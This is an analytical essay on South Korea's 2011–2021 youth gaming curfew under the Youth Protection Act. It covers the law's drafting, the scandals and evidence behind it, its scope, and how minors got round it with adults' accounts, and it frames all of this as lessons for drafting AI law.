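# South Korea's youth gaming curfew, 2011 to 2021, and its lessons for drafting AI law after a scandal

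## The curfew in outline

South Korea's youth gaming curfew was a law that barred companies from providing online games to anyone under 16 between midnight and 6 a.m. It was in force from 20 November 2011 to the end of 2021. Korean lawyers called it the forced shutdown system, and the press called it the shutdown law or, because play stopped at midnight, the Cinderella law. *Status and Problems of Online Game Regulations for Juvenile Protection* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2015) gives its two aims as preventing game addiction among adolescents and ensuring that they got a minimum amount of sleep.

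Few governments had tried anything like it. The *2012 White Paper on Korean Games* (2013), a survey by the state-run Korea Creative Content Agency (KOCCA), calls 2011 a historic year for the world's game industry because legally enforced limits on minors' night-time play began then. Thailand had a 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. shutdown for under-18s from July 2003, but Kim and colleagues explain that it was a government recommendation that companies could decline.

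### What the law required

The curfew was one article of the Youth Protection Act, which also restricts the sale of alcohol, tobacco and obscene material to minors. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English text, *Youth Protection Act* (2014), a two-line sentence bars providers of Internet games from offering them to juveniles under 16 "between 12 midnight and 6 A.M."

The curfew's scope depended mostly on the term "Internet game", which the Act defines as a game product "provided in real time" over an information and communications network. The Act borrows the meaning of "game product" and "network" from two other statutes. The definition covered multiplayer games that depended on a company's servers, but not games that a child installed on a computer and played alone, offline. Kim and colleagues read the term as covering any game that needs an internet connection, whatever the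 device and however many people play. Legislators separately set mobile games aside and promised to reconsider them in two years, as Yoon (2011) reported in *Online game shutdown proves controversial* in April 2011.

The curfew placed the duty on game companies. A 14-year-old who found a way to play at 3 a.m. committed no offence, and neither did a parent who allowed it, but parents could not waive the rule for their children. Anyone who provided a game in breach of the curfew faced up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 10 million won (about 9,000 US dollars in 2011), the same maximum that the Act sets for selling alcohol or cigarettes to a minor. The company could be fined alongside the responsible employee unless it had taken due care to prevent the breach.

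Milder articles in the same chapter required companies to get a parent's consent before an under-16 could open an account, and to tell parents about a game's rating, charges and permitted hours of play. The chapter also let the government offer counselling and treatment to young people harmed by gaming.

### The dates

Popular accounts often confuse the dates, partly because a Korean act has three: the vote in the National Assembly, the promulgation (official publication) and the day it takes effect.

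| Step | The curfew | Its repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Government proposal | 2010 | 25 August 2021 |
| National Assembly vote | 29 April 2011 | 11 November 2021 |
| Promulgation | 19 May 2011 | 7 December 2021 |
| Entry into force | 20 November 2011 | 1 January 2022 |

The Assembly passed the curfew bill on 29 April 2011 and voted down an amendment to cover everyone under 19, as The Korea Times reported the next day in *Assembly passes online game curfew bill for youth* (2011). Some accounts date the vote to 19 May, which is the promulgation date in *Korean Regulation of the Shutdown Law (셧다운제)* (Mielewczyk, 2022), a Polish legal scholar's study of the curfew. Ministers announced in August 2021 that they would abolish the curfew, but it bound companies for four more months. The tracker of age-check laws in ungovr's *South Korea* (2026) sets out the later steps towards abolition, and *Shutdown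 System Abolished from 2022... Only the 'Game Time Selection System' Remains* (Han, 2021) confirms the final one. The curfew was in force for ten years and six weeks.

The curfew stopped applying on a player's sixteenth birthday, though Global Voices' *South Korea* (2013) describes it as applying to teenagers "aged 16 and under". Legal writing refers to it by two article numbers because it began as Article 23-3 of the Act and became Article 26 after the Assembly rewrote the whole statute in September 2011.

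### Two ministries and two systems

Two ministries with conflicting jobs were responsible for young people's gaming. The Ministry of Gender Equality and Family (the Gender Equality Ministry) ran youth protection. It proposed the curfew bill, and Global Voices describes it as widening the law's scope despite criticism. The Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism (the Culture Ministry) promoted the game industry's growth. It worked under a separate statute, the *Game Industry Promotion Act*, whose first article lists developing the national economy as a purpose (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2018). According to The Korea Times, online game exports passed a billion dollars in 2008, fifty times what the country earned abroad from films.

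The Culture Ministry also favored limits on young people's gaming, but it objected to imposing them by law. In April 2010, according to CRIN's *SOUTH KOREA* (2010), it called on game companies to shut out school-age players from midnight to 8 a.m., two hours longer than the eventual curfew. It had already recommended self-regulation in 2009, and Kim and colleagues report that the industry's campaign in response had little effect because few companies joined.

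Each ministry first drafted its own amendment, but they had to cooperate because the subject crossed both their jurisdictions. After several failed bills, they ended up with two parallel systems. The Gender Equality Ministry got the curfew, and the Culture Ministry got what became the Game Time Selection System, also called the selective shutdown system. The Assembly added the Culture Ministry's system to the Game Industry Promotion Act in July 2011, and it took effect on 22 January 2012.

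Under the Game Time Selection System, a player under 18, or a parent or guardian, can ask a game company to block play at certain hours or cap it at a daily total, and the company must comply. Companies must also display the time elapsed during play, post warnings against excessive use, and send minors and their guardians details of time and money spent. The Culture Minister can demand data on these measures and order a company to improve them, and the company must report back within ten days. Ignoring such an order carries up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won, so the voluntary system has a higher maximum fine than the curfew had. By 2021 the duty to offer the system applied to companies with annual sales above 30 billion won, according to Han.

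The weakness of the Game Time Selection System is that it does nothing until somebody applies, whereas the curfew covered every under-16 automatically. Until 2021, each game also required a separate application. Mielewczyk, drawing on Korean legal scholarship, says that families used the system in a negligible number of cases. Kang reported in *Abolition of Game Shutdown Law... Unified into Time Selection System* that when the ministries announced the end of the curfew, they promised to simplify applications by having a single body, the Game Culture Foundation, handle them for all games and by letting teachers and social workers apply too.

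The two statutes used different age limits and different terms. The curfew applied to children under 16, while the Youth Protection Act generally sets its age limit at 19 and the Game Industry Promotion Act defines a juvenile as someone under 18. The Youth Protection Act's chapter on games used the term "addiction", while the Game Industry Promotion Act tended to use the milder "excessive immersion". The 2021 repeal act put both terms in the chapter's title. Every two years, the Gender Equality Minister had to consult the Culture Minister and assess whether the curfew still covered the right games, using a procedure to be set out in the Culture Ministry's statute.

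### How companies knew a player's age

The curfew for under-16s depended on checking players' ages, but the legal article imposing it set out no method for doing so. Korean companies could already use the resident registration number, a thirteen-digit identity number that every citizen has and whose first six digits are the holder's date of birth. Korean websites commonly asked new users for a name and number and checked that the two matched. CRIN noted that when the Culture Ministry pressed companies to limit children's play in 2010, it asked them to monitor these numbers for the player's age. Parents could also choose to be notified if someone used their number online.

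The check was inexpensive and fast, but it established less than the law required. It could show that a number belonged to a 40-year-old but not that the 40-year-old was at the keyboard, so children could play using a parent's identity. Yoon's report from before the vote listed the costs that companies expected to bear for more servers to hold personal data, stronger security, and checks for stolen identities. The amendment that introduced the Game Time Selection System, two months after the curfew began, also explicitly required game companies to verify real names and ages, so that duty was in the Culture Ministry's statute.

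Many young Koreans played in PC bangs, which Chambers' *Gaming Law 2022* (2022), a guide by the Korean law firm Kim & Chang, describes as internet cafés where customers pay to play multiplayer games. The law classes a PC bang as a "business of providing Internet computer game facilities", and its owner must register with the local government. Minors may play there but may not work there, and the owner may admit them only during hours that the government fixes by decree. The curfew instead bound the company that ran the game, so it applied to a 15-year-old's account at home as well as in a café.

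### Why online games, and why in 2011

The law against late-night gaming did not mention consoles, which made sense in the Korean market. KOCCA (2013) put the domestic game market for 2011 at 8.8 trillion won, more than double its size in 2003. Online games accounted for 70.8 percent of that, and PC bangs, which mostly sold time on the same games, for another 19.5 percent. Console games accounted for 3.0 percent and mobile games for 4.8 percent. But mobile sales had grown by a third in a year, and that growth rate should have worried drafters more than any other figure in the table.

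In the agency's survey figures, cited by Kim and colleagues, 76.4 percent of players aged 15 to 19 also named online games as their favourite kind. Kim and colleagues argue that these games are harder to stop playing than offline ones. In a large role-playing game, thousands of people share one continuing world, players must spend many hours developing a character before it can take a full part, and a teenager who logs off leaves a group of friends still playing. The survey does not test this argument about design.

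It is less clear how many children the rule affected. The survey found that 10.2 percent of those aged 9 to 14, and 18.0 percent of those aged 15 to 19, played between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. That window opens two hours before the curfew did, and most of the older group were too old to be covered. The share of under-16s who played during curfew hours was probably smaller than these figures. Young players also spent little. An analyst whom Yoon quotes put the average online player's monthly spending at 25,160 won, against 6,794 won for players under 14, and expected no immediate effect on the companies. The industry objected more to compliance costs and to the impression abroad that Korean games were harmful than to lost sales.

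People still cite the curfew in arguments about technology law, although it has been repealed. Mielewczyk wrote his study for European readers who were considering limits on games and social media. He argues that legislators must protect minors from the misuse of both, but that the Korean rule interfered deeply with minors' freedom and failed to produce the expected results. In Korea the argument has moved on to rules that remain from the curfew period. Open Net Korea's *Minors' Digital Rights Trapped in State Paternalism* (2026) criticises a Constitutional Court ruling of 27 November 2025 that upheld compulsory identity checks for online games. Legislators who write AI rules after a public scandal face much the same work as the Korean drafters did. They have to judge what the scandal is evidence of, which products to cover and how to tell a child from an adult. The rule must survive a challenge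 on rights. Once it is in force, someone has to find out whether it works, and someone must have the authority and the motive to change it if it does not.

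## Reading the scandals: what drove the 2011 law

When the National Assembly passed the curfew in April 2011, The Korea Times traced it to "a series of tragic incidents", among them the deaths of players who would not rest and the killing of a parent over gaming. Most of the incidents made the news in 2010, but the proposal for a midnight shutdown was more than six years old by the time of the vote. The people who first made it were worried that teenagers were not getting enough sleep.

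### The campaign before the scandals

Korean civic groups first proposed closing online games to teenagers after midnight in October 2004. Their aim, according to Global Voices, was to protect teenagers' right to sleep. The fullest account of how the curfew became law is Hong's (홍, 2013) sociology dissertation, *문화산업 입법과정의 사회정치적 정당성에 관한 연구*. Hong finds that the campaign of 2004 and 2005 made little progress. The groups did little organising, the public was not much interested, and the government was promoting games as a growth industry. Kim Jae-kyung, a member of the conservative Grand National Party, introduced a shutdown bill in 2005. Critics in the Assembly objected that the means did not fit the aim, that the effect was doubtful and that the legal basis was weak. The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended, and official policy on problem gaming became self-regulation by the companies.

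Kim (2014), in *Techno-Sociological Analysis on Internet Game Addiction Controversy*, lists a second set of bills that ran alongside the shutdown bills and dealt with internet addiction in general.

| Year | Proposal | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Night-time shutdown (Kim Jae-kyung) | Lapsed at the end of the term |
| 2006 | Separate act on addiction to online services (Kim Hee-jung) | Failed |
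| 2008 | Night-time shutdown again (Kim Jae-kyung) | Stalled, then merged into the 2010 text |
| 2008 | Separate act on internet addiction (Han Sun-kyo) | Failed |
| 2009 | Night-time shutdown with parental consent and addiction warnings (Choi Young-hee) | Merged into the 2010 text |
| 2009 | One article on internet addiction in the Framework Act on National Informatization | Passed |
| 2010 | Two more separate addiction acts (Lee Seong-heon, Choi In-ki) | Failed |

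Kim argues that the seemingly minor 2009 article mattered a great deal. It introduced "internet addiction" into Korean law, defining it as damage to a person's physical, mental or social functioning, caused by excessive use, that the person cannot easily recover from. The state agency that ran the prevention programme officially acknowledged that researchers had reached no consensus on the concept. By 2011, according to the agency, 87.7 percent of people knew the term, mostly from television.

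The campaigners had also become better organised. From 2006, according to Hong, groups concerned with children's physical and mental health joined a coalition, the People's Solidarity for Children's Health, which issued statements and petitioned the Assembly for a law. Their opponents stayed scattered. Support for a shutdown was already overtaking support for self-regulation before the worst headlines of 2010 appeared.

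In 2010 the Assembly's committee on gender equality and family merged the 2008 and 2009 shutdown bills into its own bill. The wording came from bills by individual members of both main parties, though the press called it the Gender Equality Ministry's bill and the ministry certainly drove it. The committee said the bill's purpose was to prevent addiction to internet games, which families and schools could no longer manage alone. The purpose, as Kim quotes it, doesn't mention sleep, which was the whole reason for the 2004 proposal.

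### The incidents

The case that did most to make gaming a national worry involved adult players, a father aged 41 and a mother aged 25. In early March 2010 the Associated Press (2010) reported their arrest in Suwon, just south of Seoul, after their three-month-old daughter had starved. They had been spending four to six hours a day in internet cafés, where they raised a virtual child in an online game, and feeding their daughter one bottle a day. On 24 September 2009 they came home from a night of play and found her dead. In May 2010 the Suwon court called their conduct unforgivable. The Associated Press's *Internet addicts guilty of starving baby to death* describes a country shocked by the case and newly worried about online gaming.

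A midnight ban for under-16s would not have affected either parent. It is also unclear whether the case was mainly about games. A police officer quoted in The Next Web's *South Korean couple let baby starve to death* said that the couple had no jobs and a premature baby, seemed to have lost the will to live normally, and used the game to escape. Scientific American's *New Film Examines if Internet Addiction Led to a Baby's Death*, about a later documentary on the couple, puts their "Internet addiction" in quotation marks and calls it "supposed". A drafter who took the officer's reading seriously would have looked at home visits to premature babies or support for unemployed parents, but neither came up in the argument about the curfew.

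Police said that in February 2010 a 22-year-old beat his mother to death for nagging him about gaming, then used her credit card to play for hours, according to *SKorea targets Internet addicts; 2 million hooked*, an Associated Press report from April (Yoon, 2010). The curfew would not have applied to him either, since he was six years over the final age limit and three years over the one campaigners had wanted.

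The only prominent killing by someone young enough to fall under the curfew came in November 2010. According to Associated Press' *SKorean police* (2010), a 15-year-old in Busan strangled his mother after she scolded him for playing computer games, and then killed himself. His sister told police that he had been playing violent internet games for two or three years. The curfew would have covered his online play from midnight to 6 a.m., but the quarrel began on a Monday night over gaming in general, and nothing in the police account ties it to those hours. A supporter could fairly answer that a parent has less to fight about if a company switches the game off, but the boy could still have played in the evening, with a mother who objected. The killing also came five months after the ministries had agreed on the bill's text, so it may have helped the bill pass but cannot have inspired it.

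Older cases circulated too. A blogger translated by Global Voices recalled a middle-school pupil who killed his younger brother in 2001. The media and government had blamed the pupil's addiction to games. The games were *The Legend of Heroes* and *Ys Eternal*, both single-player titles that run on a home computer without a server, so a law on games "provided in real time" over a network would not have applied to them.

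Deaths during play are harder to judge. In Yoon's Korea Times report of April 2011, the Alliance for Love of Children, a campaign group, cites teenagers who died while gaming, but the report gives no names, ages or times. The Economist's *Game over*, from the same month, mentions claims that marathon sessions in PC bangs had led to violence and deaths. The curfew could in principle have interrupted an all-night session by a child under 16. But other rules already limited the hours when PC bang owners could admit minors, so enforcing those rules would have had the same effect there.

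The case that best fitted the law's purpose never became a scandal. The Associated Press report from April 2010 opens with Lee Mi-hwa, whose 15-year-old son stayed up most nights gaming, was failing at school, and hit her when she tried to make him log off. She showed the reporter her bruises and hoped that a planned night-time shutdown would be his "saving grace". A midnight ban at least addresses the harms in this case, which were lost sleep and a parent who could not enforce a bedtime. But by the time the statutory curfew began in November 2011, her son would have been 16 or older, too old for it to apply to him.

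Cases like these are also a poor basis for policy because nearly every child plays games. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which 91.3 percent of Koreans aged 9 to 14 played them, so a reporter who looks for a gaming habit in a child who has done something terrible will almost always find one. The psychiatrist Kim Tae-hoon, who treated teenagers, told the Associated Press that heavy internet use was often a symptom of another disorder, such as depression or attention deficit disorder. The legal scholar Park Jong-hyun observes in *The Significance and Limit of Internet Regulation Policies to Protect Juvenile* (박, 2011) that the Assembly legislated while it was still in doubt whether game addiction caused juvenile crime at all.

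### What lawmakers knew

The best-known number came from the National Information Society Agency, a state body that had surveyed internet addiction since 2002. The Korea Times report of April 2011 puts the agency's 2009 count at 938,000 addicted teenagers, or about one in seven of the roughly seven million South Koreans aged 10 to 19.

Kim and colleagues later gave a much higher rate, 22.4 percent of those aged 10 to 19 against 14.0 percent of adults, and attributed it to the agency's 2011 survey. The figure is doubtful because Kim, in a paper published a year earlier, reports that the agency announced a rate of around 10 percent of all users every year, and the overall rate should fall between 14.0 and 22.4 percent. Either the two papers define addiction differently or one of them has the number wrong. The 22.4 percent also includes people the agency considered only potentially at risk.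 In any case, the Assembly voted in April 2011 and is unlikely to have had the results of a survey from that year.

Other estimates varied even more. Eo Gee-jun, who ran a body called the Korea Computer Life Institute, estimated that 26 percent of teenagers and three in ten adults were addicted gamers. Kim cites a report that 39.8 percent of Koreans would count as internet addicts under criteria that psychologists had adapted from those for substance abuse. She remarks that a disorder affecting four in ten people starts to look like ordinary behaviour. She adds that researchers struggled to find a significant difference in school or social adjustment between people who spent a lot of time online and those who did not.

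Even a reliable addiction rate would have been little help in judging a midnight curfew, because the agency measured internet use of every kind, at every hour, and included people aged 19 and older. Lawmakers needed to know how many under-16s played online games after midnight, and to have some idea of what those children would do if the games stopped. The Alliance for Love of Children came closest with its claim that 26.7 percent of high-school students played after midnight. But Korean high-school students are mostly 16 to 18, so the final law didn't cover most of them.

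Supporters also cited a study from Seoul National University's nuclear medicine department that had found irregularities in the brains of game addicts resembling those in cocaine addicts. The finding may be a reason to take heavy gaming seriously, but it does not establish that gaming caused the irregularities, and it has no bearing on whether six hours without online games would help.

The Gender Equality Ministry also commissioned a cost-benefit study of the shutdown, a research report by Lee Hae-kuk dated 2010. In its written defence of the law, which Kim analyses, the ministry put the social and economic cost of internet addiction among under-15s at between 427.9 billion and 903.9 billion won. It included indirect costs and lost productivity, and counted a child's lost study time as lost production. The high estimate is more than twice the low one, but a bigger problem is that both cover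 the cost of all such addiction. To estimate the curfew's benefit, the ministry would have needed to know what fraction of the addiction a midnight ban would prevent, and no country had run a compulsory ban it could have learned this from.

In March 2011, a month before the vote, Kim Ho-gyun and Ko Young-sam published *Estimation Method of the Social Costs of the Internet Addiction* (김 and 고, 2011). They described it as the first attempt in the field to develop a way of estimating these costs. They borrowed the approach that health economists use for illnesses.

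### What parents and teenagers thought

Public opinion was clearer, at least among mothers. Choi, Yong and Kim (최, 용 and 김, 2011), in *청소년 게임이용에 대한 학부모의 인식 조사 연구*, surveyed 600 mothers of schoolchildren in Seoul and other large cities. When asked to rank six media, including television, films and comics, by the harm they did to children, 61 percent put games first and 26 percent put the internet first. More than 70 percent agreed that games were a "perpetrator" that harmed young people, and 5 percent disagreed. About a quarter thought it likely or very likely that their own child was addicted, which the researchers considered an overestimate.

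The same mothers gave quite different answers about responsibility. When asked who was ultimately to blame for a young person's addiction, 51.3 percent chose the young person, 27.8 percent the parents and 14.8 percent game companies. When asked about its root cause, 59.5 percent chose the player's lack of self-control. Ninety-five percent would let their children play if they kept to agreed hours, and only a third had ever tried the games their children played.

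The mothers surveyed thought games were harmful, wanted limits on playing time, and doubted that their children could keep to any. Politicians could easily read these answers as a mandate for the curfew, but the answers gave just as much support to a tool for parents, such as the Game Time Selection System. The survey had no question comparing the two.

*A Study on Cognition and Policy of Shutdown System of Adolescent* (Lee [이], 2011), submitted days after the vote, found that only 17.5 percent of the adolescents surveyed had heard of the shutdown. The respondents considered game addiction a serious problem, and about half thought the shutdown would be effective.

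### The case for the curfew

The supporters' best argument was that children under 16 should be asleep between midnight and 6 a.m. It did not depend on the weak evidence about addiction, or on settling what addiction is. The Alliance for Love of Children called sleep a child's basic right and denied that the aim was to restrict the game industry. A mother of two whose blog The Korea Times quoted doubted that the shutdown could fully protect children from addiction, but she supported it because she could not see why companies were fighting so hard for hours when children ought to be in bed. On this view, the curfew took very little from anybody, since it left the other 18 hours of the day untouched.

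Supporters also argued against leaving the matter to parents. Kim and colleagues doubted that parents who were not used to computers could step in effectively. The Gender Equality Ministry warned that where parent and child could not agree on hours, conflict might break out at home with unpredictable consequences. It therefore refused to rely on the Culture Ministry's opt-in system, under which a parent had to request the block and the child would know who had requested it. This is a serious concern in a household like Lee Mi-hwa's. A rule that applies to everyone also removes some of the pressure to keep playing, because a 14-year-old who logs off at midnight is no longer deserting friends of the same age.

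The government had chosen self-regulation in 2005, but the industry did not launch its Green Game Campaign until 2009, and the campaign achieved little. Kim and colleagues note that the industry launched it only after politicians had begun to discuss a shutdown seriously. An Assembly member in 2010 could reasonably conclude that companies would act only under threat of a law, and that the threat was losing its effect.

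In April 2010, the Culture Ministry and the large game companies also proposed a joint scheme to block under-18s from three popular games between midnight and 8 a.m., starting later that year. Nexon, one of the biggest companies, called it a first step against addiction. The Assembly could have treated the scheme as a trial and looked at several months of results before it voted. Instead, the arguments that The Korea Times reported on the eve of the vote drew on addiction counts, brain scans and crimes.

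Kim criticises the premise that only the state could solve the problem. To make that case, she argues, the ministry had to treat parents and teachers as incompetent. Film and game ratings had already trained Korean parents to obey an official age limit rather than treat it as advice, and a compulsory curfew would give them even less practice at deciding for themselves. Her argument has force as a long-run worry but offers little to a mother whose son is hitting her. Kim accepts that parents need help, so long as the state's judgment supplements theirs.

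### How the ministries shaped the text

By mid-2010 few people in government opposed every limit on night-time play, but two ministries still disagreed over whose limit it would be. According to Hong, the dispute was so fierce that the Prime Minister's Office and the Blue House, the president's office, had to mediate. The ministries finished a joint text on 3 June 2010, but haggling over its terms lasted until the following spring. Hong concludes that the disputed clauses were settled mostly by political bargaining, with little agreement on the evidence.

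The quarrel also explains why the two statutes name the problem differently. The Culture Ministry and the industry preferred the term "over-immersion", which Kim traces to about 2005, because they did not accept that heavy gaming was a disease. Kim thinks that neither side had a sound concept. Researchers who used "over-immersion" took most of their diagnostic questions from the addiction scales they were rejecting. They also could not agree on an English translation, and used "indulgence", "overuse" and even "addiction" in their papers.

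Bargaining changed the law's coverage more than its principle. Kim and colleagues report that the bill passed only after two years of discussion and a cut in the age limit from 19 to 16. Shin Ji-ho of the governing Grand National Party proposed a floor amendment to restore the limit to 19, but it failed. The law also deferred coverage of mobile games for two years. The Alliance for Love of Children said it regretted both concessions and blamed lobbying by game companies for the years of delay. It pointed out that children played essentially the same games on their phones. According to The Economist, more than 700,000 South Korean children already owned smartphones, and some 50 parents' associations wanted the curfew extended to smartphones before it had begun.

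Both concessions reduced coverage of the group for which the evidence was strongest. Older teenagers were much more likely than younger children to play late at night, and the Alliance's own 26.7 percent figure was for high schools. Setting the age at 16 was defensible, since younger children have less self-control and a 17-year-old has a stronger claim to decide. But the compromise left out most of the young people who played late at night, which weakened the law as a way of reducing late-night gaming, and it kept the compulsion that critics objected to.

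The Gender Equality Ministry overreached at least once. Global Voices reported that the ministry's proposal of 18 March 2011 would also have taken one percent of game companies' revenue for a ministry-run fund to prevent addiction. The backlash was immediate, and some critics thought a ministry responsible for sex crimes and trafficking was spending its time on trivia. The law passed six weeks later without the levy, though a member of the governing party proposed it again in 2013.

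Hong's explanation for why the opponents lost, despite a loud campaign in those last months, is that public argument counts most while legislators are deciding whether a law is needed at all. Once they turn to age limits and exemptions, the bargaining happens in private. The industry and its allies mobilised hard in 2010 and 2011, but they were still arguing that no shutdown was necessary when the question had become what kind of shutdown to have. Their campaign gained them little, and the concessions on age and phones came through the ministries.

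### Was it a hasty law?

The 2011 law took six and a half years to get from the first proposal to the vote, with three shutdown bills along the way, and seven members spoke in the final floor debate. But parts of the process were quick. Police arrested the Suwon couple in March 2010, the government promised restrictions on popular games the same month, and the ministries had their joint text by early June. In the spring of 2011, a one-percent levy on the whole industry was proposed and dropped within six weeks.

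The curfew proposal predated the scandals. Bills from 2008 and 2009 would already have closed online games to minors from midnight to 6 a.m., and both were waiting in committee before the Suwon case became public. Hong's account suggests that the scandals changed the policy's purpose. In 2005 its supporters talked about sleep, and critics in the Assembly could calmly ask whether it would help minors get any. By 2010 the public had come to see game addiction as an illness and a cause of crime, and Hong argues that this overwhelmed questions about whether the curfew was suitable or would work. Choi and Min's *An Impact Analysis of Shut down System on the Trust to Government* (2013) records that many people still doubted that the curfew could cure excessive gaming or that anyone could enforce it.

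Park Hye-kyung, who directed a government-funded counselling centre for internet addiction, also warned in April 2010 that clever children would quickly find a way around a shutdown. A year later, critics in The Korea Times pointed out that the shutdown would not apply to foreign games.

It is difficult to say how much the incidents affected the outcome. Opinion had been moving towards a shutdown since 2006, and the campaigners had a single organisation. The bill also had determined sponsors in committee, which the 2005 bill had lacked and which Hong considers decisive. A curfew might well have passed without the Suwon or Busan cases, perhaps a year or two later. The law can fairly be called reactive in its timing and in the ministry's public case for it, but "hasty" fits less well because the Assembly had plenty of time. It spent most of that time on whether to have a curfew and which ministry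 should run it. When the law took effect, the 2005 objection that a night-time block might not achieve its aim was still unanswered.

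## Choosing what to cover and checking ages: how minors got round the curfew

The curfew could affect players only in the games it covered, and only if the company running a game knew which players were under 16. The National Assembly wrote a short definition of the covered games and let companies use whatever identity checks they had. Both choices were reasonable for the online PC games that had worried campaigners, but they caused trouble when companies had to apply them to other games.

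### What counted as an "Internet game"

Kim and colleagues thought the curfew's scope was fairly clear when the Act was read with the two statutes it referred to. The Act's definition, a game "provided in real time" over a network, suited large role-playing games. These run on the company's servers, so the company can end a child's session at midnight by closing the connection, which isn't possible with a game on a disc.

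Phones and consoles also had online games by 2011, and on a plain reading the definition covered those too. The ministries kept them out by agreement. On 4 November 2011, sixteen days before the curfew began, Caoili (2011), in *This Week In Korean Online Gaming News*, passed on a report from the Korean site This Is Game that the two ministries would leave out console games as well as mobile ones for two years. Their reason was that online gaming addiction was a less serious problem on those platforms. By late November the position was roughly this:

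| Kind of game | Under the curfew? |
|---|---|
| Online PC game with registered accounts | Yes |
| Any game played offline | No, because it uses no network |
| Older boxed PC game with online play but no age check | No, by exception |
| Mobile game | No, deferred for two years |
| Console game played online | Disputed: first reported as deferred, but Sony and Microsoft acted as if it was covered |

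The ministries' reason was fair for 2011, when phones and consoles together made up less than 8 percent of the domestic market. But it was based on what people played before the restriction, and phone games were already catching on. In KOCCA figures that Kim and colleagues cite, the share of players who named mobile games as their favourite rose from 8.4 percent in 2010 to 15.3 percent in 2011. Caoili's round-up also reports that Apple had opened a games section in its Korean App Store, after the government dropped its ban on mobile games that its own ratings board had not rated. The government therefore made phone games easier to get in the same month that it barred children from PC games at night.

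The exception for older PC games is harder to defend, although a publisher cannot easily rebuild a game it sold years earlier. Caoili's example is Blizzard's old Battle.net, which carried online matches for the original *StarCraft*. It could not verify age, and the ministries exempted services of that kind. A company that had built an age check therefore had to enforce the curfew, while a company without one could keep serving 13-year-olds at 3 a.m. Some Korean companies complained of discrimination because they gained little from the exemptions. They rarely made console or boxed PC games, while Western publishers made many of both.

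### The two-yearly review

The Youth Protection Act allowed for changes in the market by requiring a review of the curfew's scope every two years, after which the Gender Equality Minister had to take measures for improvement. A transitional clause in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English text of the Act brought the first review forward to 20 November 2012, the curfew's first anniversary. By then, mobile and console companies were only halfway through the two-year exemption that the ministries had reportedly given them. The first review could therefore hardly add mobile and console games, the products most likely to need adding, unless the ministers broke that agreement.

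The duty was also narrow. The article did not require ministers to find out how many children were playing on someone else's account, or whether any child was sleeping longer. It set no deadline for updating an outdated scope, and it gave the task to the ministry that had championed the curfew.

The curfew never covered phones. When the ministries announced in August 2021 that they would abolish it, they conceded that it did not reflect changes in the gaming environment (Bahk, *Korea to lift game curfew for children*, 2021).

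### Why Sony and Microsoft shut out more players than the law required

Some minors who played on consoles lost online access during the day as well as at night. On 16 November 2011, four days before the curfew began, the American broadcaster Voice of America reported in *Sony to Bar Play Station Use for South Korean Youths* that Sony would bar South Koreans under 16 from its PlayStation online network altogether rather than try to comply with the night-time rule. From 18 November, under-16s could neither open accounts nor log in to existing ones. The gaming site Kotaku Australia noted that the curfew had originally been reported as not affecting consoles.

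These children thus lost the service all day, even if they had never played late, though the law banned only six hours of play a night. The children could still play offline, and since the console market was small, probably few were affected.

Sony evidently had some record of its users' ages, because it shut them out by age. It lacked a system for switching some accounts off at midnight and on again at 6 a.m., and the time to build one. Ubergizmo's *Sony PSN to shutdown at night for underaged Korean players* (2011) reports that Sony and Microsoft both found it difficult to do this at such short notice. In addition, Microsoft did not collect ages from all its Korean players, so it could not tell whom to disconnect.

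Companies that expected the curfew to cover them had nearly seven months to prepare after the vote. Console companies had reason to think it wouldn't cover them, and if the ministries were still changing their position on consoles in early November, Sony had about two weeks to prepare.

The threat of prison also pushed companies towards caution. The Act lets ministers and local officials issue corrective orders for many lesser breaches, such as missing labels, but not for breaking the curfew, so a company could not count on an official warning before a prosecution. It could escape a fine if it had taken "due care", but the article on the curfew did not define this. A company with a small console business in Korea had only the spending of a few young players to lose, so banning them all was the cheapest way to avoid the risk.

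The console bans later grew to include teenagers the curfew had never covered. In November 2012, Microsoft stopped letting under-18s in Korea join Xbox Live, its online service, and required new users to verify their age by mobile phone. Daum's *Critics call time on 'shutdown law'*, a news feature from July 2021, attributes this policy to the curfew and notes that it also shut out 16- and 17-year-olds. According to the feature, the policy became a national embarrassment when Microsoft moved *Minecraft* players to the same accounts. Sony took its online store down in June 2012 to rebuild it, and when the PlayStation network returned in 2013 it excluded under-18s, according to Kotaku.

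The curfew may not be the only cause of Sony's second ban. Kotaku attributes the ban to a law that took effect on 1 July 2012, and the ban's age limit of 18 fits the Culture Ministry's rules on parental consent and playing time better than it fits a curfew for under-16s. Two statutes with different age limits were in force by then. A global company with one account system could comply with both by applying the higher limit, but this shut out 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the curfew did not cover.

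### Someone else's account

On PCs, where the curfew clearly applied, the workaround that comes up most often is using an adult's account. Companies had to verify a player's identity at registration but had no duty to check again at login, so a child using their mother's account at 1 a.m. was treated as an adult.

The mother might have opened the account for her son or lent him her password. He might have copied her ID number, or an older brother's, without asking, or used one stolen from a stranger. The company would see a valid adult in every case, so its records could not show how common each was. Anyone who wanted to know would have had to ask children and parents.

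When the curfew began in November 2011, many teenagers could get round it without doing anything new because they already had accounts in a parent's name, according to critics cited in a news report. The report was reposted in *South Korea Blocks Late-Night Online Gaming for Adolescents*, on the technology forum Slashdot. Such accounts were already useful for other purposes, such as playing games rated for adults.

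The most quoted evidence comes from a panel that This Is Game convened about a month after the curfew began. TechSpot reported that the panel judged the effect on young players to be "nominal". Maemi, a young panellist, said many children logged in through a parent's or another adult's account. Kim JongDeuk, a game developer, said he had seen no change in the number of young or adult users playing at once, and explained that young players had moved to a parent's account.

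His explanation does not fit his figures very well. If children had moved from their own accounts to their parents', the count of young users should have fallen after midnight and the count of adult users should have risen. Neither changed, which suggests that the children who played at night had been using adult accounts all along. Alternatively, his "young" group may have included 16- to 18-year-olds, whom the curfew did not affect, or he may have compared whole days instead of the hours after midnight. The panel is useful as testimony from people close to the games, but it can't support a percentage because it was a handful of speakers on a gaming site, one of them a developer with an interest in the answer.

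There is better evidence for an upper limit on evasion. The KOCCA survey had found only about one in ten children aged 9 to 14 playing late at night, so at most that many had a reason to get round the curfew. If a later survey had found only 5 percent of children under 15 using a parent's account after midnight, that would still have been about half of the children the curfew was meant to stop.

The use of stolen numbers is the hardest part to estimate. Kim and colleagues accept that adolescents were likely to steal identities as well as borrow them. But a parent's number worked just as well as a stranger's and was usually within reach at home. Theft from strangers was therefore probably less common, though more serious for the victims.

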